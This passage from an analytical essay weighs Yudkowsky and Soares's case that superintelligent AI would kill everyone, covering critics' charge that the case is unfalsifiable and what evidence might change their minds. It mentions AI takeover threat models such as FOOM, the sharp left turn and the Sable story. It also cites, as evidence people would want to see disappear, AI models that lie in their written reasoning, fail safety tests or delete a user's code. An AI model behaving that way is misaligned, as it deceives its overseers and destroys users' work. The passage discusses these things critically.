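1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 84%.

This is still very high, but it has fallen. In practice the routes are not independent, because FOOM, the sharp left turn and the story of Sable all assume that developers will fail to align the AI. If alignment turned out to be easy, all three would fail.

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as his original argument weakened. That can be reasonable if other evidence was bad enough, and he did point to some, including MIRI's failed research and the carelessness of AI companies. But it is hard to find him saying that slower progress or better-behaved models had made him noticeably more hopeful about survival.

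His critics conclude that he lets no evidence count against his view. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because she thinks the authors use facts about current AI when these help and pure reasoning when they do not. She notes, for example, that the book answers five objections to the claim that an AI would kill everyone, such as that it might trade with people or keep them as pets, and that people had raised all five by 2008. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing that they had expected a book with such a title to be full of evidence. They run a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer.

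Barak thinks no advance in alignment would change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, since any evidence for it would come from before the critical point. He asked in the comments whether any result from current AIs could alter their expectations. One participant, speaking for themselves, wanted to see models almost never fail safety tests, lie in their written reasoning or delete a user's code. Someone also suggested a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. They said this would probably not change their overall view but would shift their expectations substantially.

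These are real tests, and current models fail them. But they are very demanding, and they don't specify how much someone should update on partial success. The critics' charge is strongest here. As with the sharp left turn, anyone who counts failures like the Portuguese one as evidence also has to give successes some weight.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about fundamentals before, so the charge goes too far if it means that he never does. When he first set out to build a superintelligence, he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He abandoned this belief in the early 2000s and came to think that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, which is now the first claim on the list. But he changed his mind because of arguments, long before there were capable AIs to observe.
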